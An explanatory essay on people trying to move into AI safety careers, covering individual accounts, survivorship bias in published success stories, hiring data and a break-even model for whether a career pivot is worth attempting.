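An applicant can learn something from a rejection without feedback, depending on the stage at which it comes. Chapman reported about 50 such rejections in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, but he was also reaching work tests and interviews, which suggested that employers took him seriously. The developer in Canada never got that far. Even an early rejection may reflect the employer as much as the applicant. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argued that many people who run hiring rounds lack expertise in both recruitment and the job itself, so they play safe by choosing people they already know.

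Applications also take time. Another EA Forum commenter suggested comparing the cost of each one with its expected benefit. If an applicant who completes the first stage has a 1% chance of an offer they value at $20,000, the expected benefit is 0.01 × $20,000 = $200. If they value their time at $20 an hour, a one-hour first stage costs $20 and is clearly worth attempting. Rmoehn sometimes spent a week on an application. At 40 hours, that would cost $800, four times the expected benefit, without counting the research he neglected meanwhile. These figures are only illustrative, but by the same reasoning, a few long applications can be less worthwhile than many short ones unless the extra effort greatly improves the odds.

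Money affected how long each person could continue. Rmoehn depended largely on one funder and had no replacement ready. Marais kept commercial clients and could go on searching, while Philippon had savings and unemployment benefits. Leonie W, who commented on Marais's post, had been out of work for 15 months and refused to give up, but did not judge people who had to.

People also stopped for reasons other than money. Rmoehn could have returned to part-time work and filled the gaps in his knowledge, but he no longer wanted to. Research left him doubting whether he was doing anything useful, whereas with software he could see whether it worked. The developer fell behind on the reading, ran out of energy and stopped a year after the internship ended, but conceded that persisting might still be the right choice. Unlike Jay, neither had set a limit beforehand. The strain can continue even for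 people who get a place on a programme. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes burnout and isolation among participants in Generator, a residency for generalists.

Some people are glad to have left. A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* had moved to a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning and wished they had moved sooner. The developer did not expect to regret the attempt, which had brought back the feeling of being good at something. Rmoehn found a software job he considered high-impact. Seven months after his farewell post, he was coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp.

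## How far can these stories be trusted as advice?

These stories can mislead readers who take them as advice. People who succeed may be more likely to post than people who fail. Writers may be wrong about what got them hired, and may have reasons to leave things out. The field also changes fast, so an account that was accurate when it appeared can soon be out of date.

### Who posts

Selection bias is error that arises when the cases one sees differ systematically from the cases that exist. Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias in which the successes are visible and the failures are missing. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on bias in the design of AI systems, gives the example of a study of only those software startups still in business. The study would probably find that successful firms have expert founders, plenty of venture capital and strong networks, but many firms that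 failed had these too.

Popular books on business success make the same mistake. They pick successful companies, look for shared habits, and turn those habits into principles. *Good, great, or lucky?* (2010), a statistical study of company profits, checked nine such books against its own results. The books mentioned 209 firms, of which only nine had done significantly better than their peers over time. The paper acknowledges that its choice of books was unscientific and that the books may have defined success differently.

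Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be for career-change stories. Suppose 1,000 people try to move into AI safety and 100 succeed. If 20% of the successes and 2% of the failures write a post, readers see 20 successes and 18 failures. About 53% of the stories end in a job, although only 10% of the attempts did. The general rule is:

odds of success among posts = true odds × (share of successes who post ÷ share of failures who post)

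Here the true odds of success are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, and people who succeed post ten times as often as people who fail. There are therefore ten success posts for every nine failure posts.

The rule can also be used to estimate the true success rate from the share of stories that end in success, but only if we know how likely people who succeed and people who fail are to post. If 53% of stories end in success and both groups are equally likely to post, the true success rate is 53%. If people who succeed are fifty times as likely to post, it is about 2%. Nobody seems to have measured these posting rates.

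80,000 Hours and BlueDot also collect stories, but they mostly interview people who already work in the field, so their collections contain few failures. Unfinished searches are also hard to count because they may still succeed. Chapman's post described an unsuccessful search in March 2025 and a successful one by June.

Many people probably leave without writing anything. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* noted that when 300 to 500 people apply for each position, many who are about as capable as the person hired will be rejected. Some eventually find other work because they need a job. They have little reason to write for a community they have left, although rmoehn and the developer in Canada both did.

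### What writers credit

Volunteering, courses and networking appear in both successful and unsuccessful accounts. Philippon volunteered and was hired, while Marais volunteered for two organisations and still had no paid work after about six months. The developer in Canada took a master's degree, worked through an online machine-learning course and got to know researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, but never reached an interview.

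Readers can't tell whether volunteering helps without knowing how common it is among people who fail. In the invented group of 1,000 people, if 80 of the 100 who succeeded and 80% of those who failed had volunteered, volunteers and non-volunteers would succeed equally often. If only 20% of those who failed had volunteered, about 31% of volunteers would succeed, against 3% of everyone else. In both cases, four out of five success stories would mention volunteering. Even the second result would not prove that volunteering caused the success, because people who can afford unpaid work may have other advantages.

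Writers usually have to work out why things happened as they did, and their explanations can change. Rmoehn revised his explanation several times in the 14 months after he left. Philippon had better evidence, because the employer said the recommendation was the main reason for the hire.

Other employers also say that referrals matter. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers and felt they could not risk hiring mistakes, so they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. MATS has an interest in this finding, since its own programme provides such endorsements, but it matches what Chapman and Philippon reported. The finding does not show which course, conference or volunteer project will lead to an endorsement for a newcomer.

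### What writers leave out

One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* did not share criticism with organisations that were also their references and were in close contact with other possible employers. Anyone who posts under their own name while looking for work has the same reason not to mention a badly run hiring process. Someone who has found a job has colleagues to consider, and may be trying to recruit readers, as Winer openly was. This is evidence that writers have an incentive to leave out criticism, but readers can't tell from the posts how often they do.

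Writers who post soon after being hired also cannot know yet how the job will turn out. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that applications and placements are easy to count, but what happens later is harder to see. Someone counted as a success may have a job that suits them badly, or may burn out quickly. Philippon could say how hard the job was because the post came after the job had ended.

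### How advice ages

Philippon found a job within about three months in 2023. A newcomer who expects the same now may be disappointed, because hiring managers interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said they receive hundreds of applications for single roles.

What employers look for has changed too. The same interviewers had earlier spoken to organisations about hiring generalists, and reported that a fellowship linked to effective altruism had for a time been a recognisable credential, but that employers now interpreted it less consistently. Language models had also made applications so easy to write that organisations could no longer rely on them to show genuine interest or clear thinking. In 2025, gergo listed the concepts, books and people that newcomers should know, but expected some of the list to matter less as the field grew.

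Individual programmes may not last. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* called Lateral Workshop perhaps the closest thing to an entry route designed for mid-career professionals, but warned that the workshop had never run before and might not run again.

AI is also changing the work. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their processes had "completely changed" in three years. Experienced engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they could recognise and correct bad designs, while junior engineers often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgment about what to research. Jay's preference for engineering skills over more mathematics may therefore be less useful to a beginner now.

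Employers' predictions can also go out of date. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. It said its broad categories of researcher still seemed sound, but demand was shifting between them.

### What a single story can establish

A single story can show that a route into AI safety exists, but not how likely it is to work for anyone else. Chapman's shows that an urban planner close to retirement can become operations director of an AI safety organisation, and it records the hours and applications this took him. Success stories may also understate the effort a typical attempt takes, because a successful search stops when the offer arrives and an unsuccessful one can continue for years.

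Some writers warn readers not to generalise from their stories. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is not meant to persuade anyone to do anything, and tells readers who want advice to find a good survey with a meaningful sample size. This is sensible, but the existing surveys are small or cover only part of the process.

Stories of failure and difficulty do find readers, as Rmoehn's farewell did, and several people replied to Marais with similar experiences. A 57-year-old commenter on *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) found Chapman's story motivating because finding a job in the field is difficult. What newcomers read may therefore be less skewed toward success than what people post. If each of the 18 failure posts in the invented example had twice as many readers as each success post, successes would make up about 36% of everything read, down from 53% but still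 far above the true 10%.

### Interviews and application counts

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced people trying to move into the field and 7 people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects position. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who seemed ready to advance immediately. An applicant described eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. With this much competition, a person can do most things right and still be rejected many times, so a story of failure is weak evidence that the writer's approach was wrong.

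Seven of the 18 people trying to move in felt they could no longer sustain the effort. That 39% can't be read as the share of all career changers who give up, because most of the 18 came to the study through the team's first article, which described how hard it was to enter the field, and struggling people may have been more likely to respond. The interviewers also did not separate those who had already succeeded from those still trying. The study may therefore make the move look harder than it is, while published success stories make it look easier.

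For the first article, the team approached about 20 organisations and based its main findings on seven interviews and one written reply. Most of these organisations worked on governance or field-building, so technical organisations were underrepresented. The researchers were funding their own attempts to enter AI safety and acknowledged that this inclined them to see a problem. They found that some employers cared most about commitment to the mission and others about professional skill, so two people with similar applications could get opposite results and, in good faith, give readers opposite advice.

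Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals, offers evidence from the selector's side. It received more than 700 applications for its first cohort and rejected most of them. Jacob, one of the organisers, wrote that the most common weakness was a poor grasp of the field's priorities. The organisers interviewed nearly everyone who explained those priorities clearly. Applications written by language models consistently did worse, partly because they made candidates sound alike.

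Jacob could compare successful and unsuccessful applicants, which the writer of a single story cannot do. But the applicants were seeking a place at a workshop rather than a job, and Jacob conceded that the organisers had surely misjudged a handful of them. The comparison shows what Lateral selected for, which may differ from what makes someone good at AI safety work.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of roughly three years of published material up to April 2026, found that sources were often outdated or unreliable. It estimated that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete such programmes in 2026. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and a tally covering several programmes gives a similar figure. The review warned that this may not apply to fellowships in general, since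 MATS is unusually prestigious and short or remote programmes may do worse.

Multiplying 3% by 80% does not give a newcomer's chance of a career in the field, because people apply to more than one fellowship and some find jobs without one. The 80% also describes people who had passed a very selective admissions process.

### When an attempt that will probably fail can be worthwhile

A career change can be worth attempting even when the chance of success is low. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, first posted as a draft in October 2025, calculates how low that chance can be before the attempt stops being worthwhile. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-30s who has saved enough to live on for six months while she tries to change careers. A failed attempt would cost her $25,000.

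The model compares what each year of searching costs with what it can be expected to gain:

- *c* is the yearly cost of searching, including lost pay.
- *r* is the number of applications per year.
- *p* is the chance that any one application leads to an offer.
- Δ*u* is the yearly gain if Alice succeeds. It combines the change in her pay and donations with the value she places on the good the new job would do.
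- *ρ* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a gain is worth for each year she must wait for it. A high rate suits someone who expects advanced AI soon, because the job's benefits may not last long.

Alice can expect *rp* offers per year of searching. An offer brings a gain of Δ*u* every year, and the whole stream is worth Δ*u*/*ρ* today. She breaks even when *rp*Δ*u*/*ρ* equals *c*, which gives the break-even chance per application:

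*p*\* = *cρ* / (*r*Δ*u*)

If Alice's cost is still $50,000 a year and she makes 24 applications a year, with a discount rate of one third and a yearly gain of $30,000, then *p*\* = (50 × 1/3) / (24 × 30), or about 2.3%. At that value, she would make about 12 applications in six months and have a 24% chance of at least one offer.

She would break even if she failed about three times in four. Success is worth $30,000 ÷ 1/3 = $90,000, so a 24% chance of it is worth about $21,800. The expected cost of the search is also about $21,800, which is less than $25,000 because she stops early if she gets an offer. A longer runway raises her overall chance of success but leaves *p*\* unchanged, because each extra month adds cost and expected benefit in the same proportion.

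The result depends heavily on the estimate of Δ*u*. If Alice has overestimated the good she would do and the true gain is $15,000, the break-even chance doubles to 4.6%. The model also leaves out job satisfaction and counts a dollar lost from her last savings the same as a dollar of spare income. It assumes that she can return to her old job if she fails. It applies only to joining existing organisations, not to founding new ones.

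Its most doubtful assumption is that each application has an independent chance of success, but a person who suits one job is more likely to suit the next. Suppose one candidate in ten had a 23% chance with each application and the other nine had no chance at all. The average chance per application would still be 2.3%, but only about 9% of candidates would get an offer within six months, instead of 24%.

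The calculation changes again when the aim is to help the whole field. If Alice gets a job, someone else does not, so her contribution is only the difference between her work and what that person would have done. Each additional applicant may improve the group that employers hire, but may also give up donating or other useful work while searching. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how widely ability varies.

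With "thin tails", the best candidates are good but not vastly better than the rest. In the author's version of this case, the person hired outperforms the person displaced by the same amount on average, however many people apply. But the chance of being hired falls as more people apply, so each extra applicant adds less. Suppose there are 20 jobs and the average candidate would do $100,000 worth of good a year. With 100 applicants, one more adds about $20,000 a year in expectation, and with 1,000, about $2,000. Beyond some point, encouraging more people to try does more harm than good.

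If candidates' ability has "heavy tails", a few candidates are many times better than the others. A larger applicant pool is more likely to include one of them, and the gap between the best candidate and the next can grow with the pool. The field might then gain from a very wide search in which nearly everyone fails. Too many people can still apply, because individuals and the field give up different things when someone applies. In one heavy-tailed example from the first draft, the field would do best with around 30,000 applicants, but more than 400,000 would find it worthwhile to apply.

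Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The author argues that organisations can sincerely recommend a gamble that mostly fails without knowing whether it finds enough good people to justify the failures. To find out, they would need data on success rates and on how candidates' abilities vary, and neither is available. The author asks employers to publish how many people apply, reach interviews and receive offers for each type of role and level of seniority.

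Some programmes publish part of this. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by the fellowship's organisers, estimates its acceptance rate and provides a calculator for deciding whether to apply. It also says that a reader's personal chance might be higher than the average. That is true of some readers, but they cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone whether they are among them. For jobs, the stories give only scattered personal totals. Chapman's one offer from 51 applications is a rate of about 2%, close to the illustrative break-even chance, but the figure comes from a search that succeeded.
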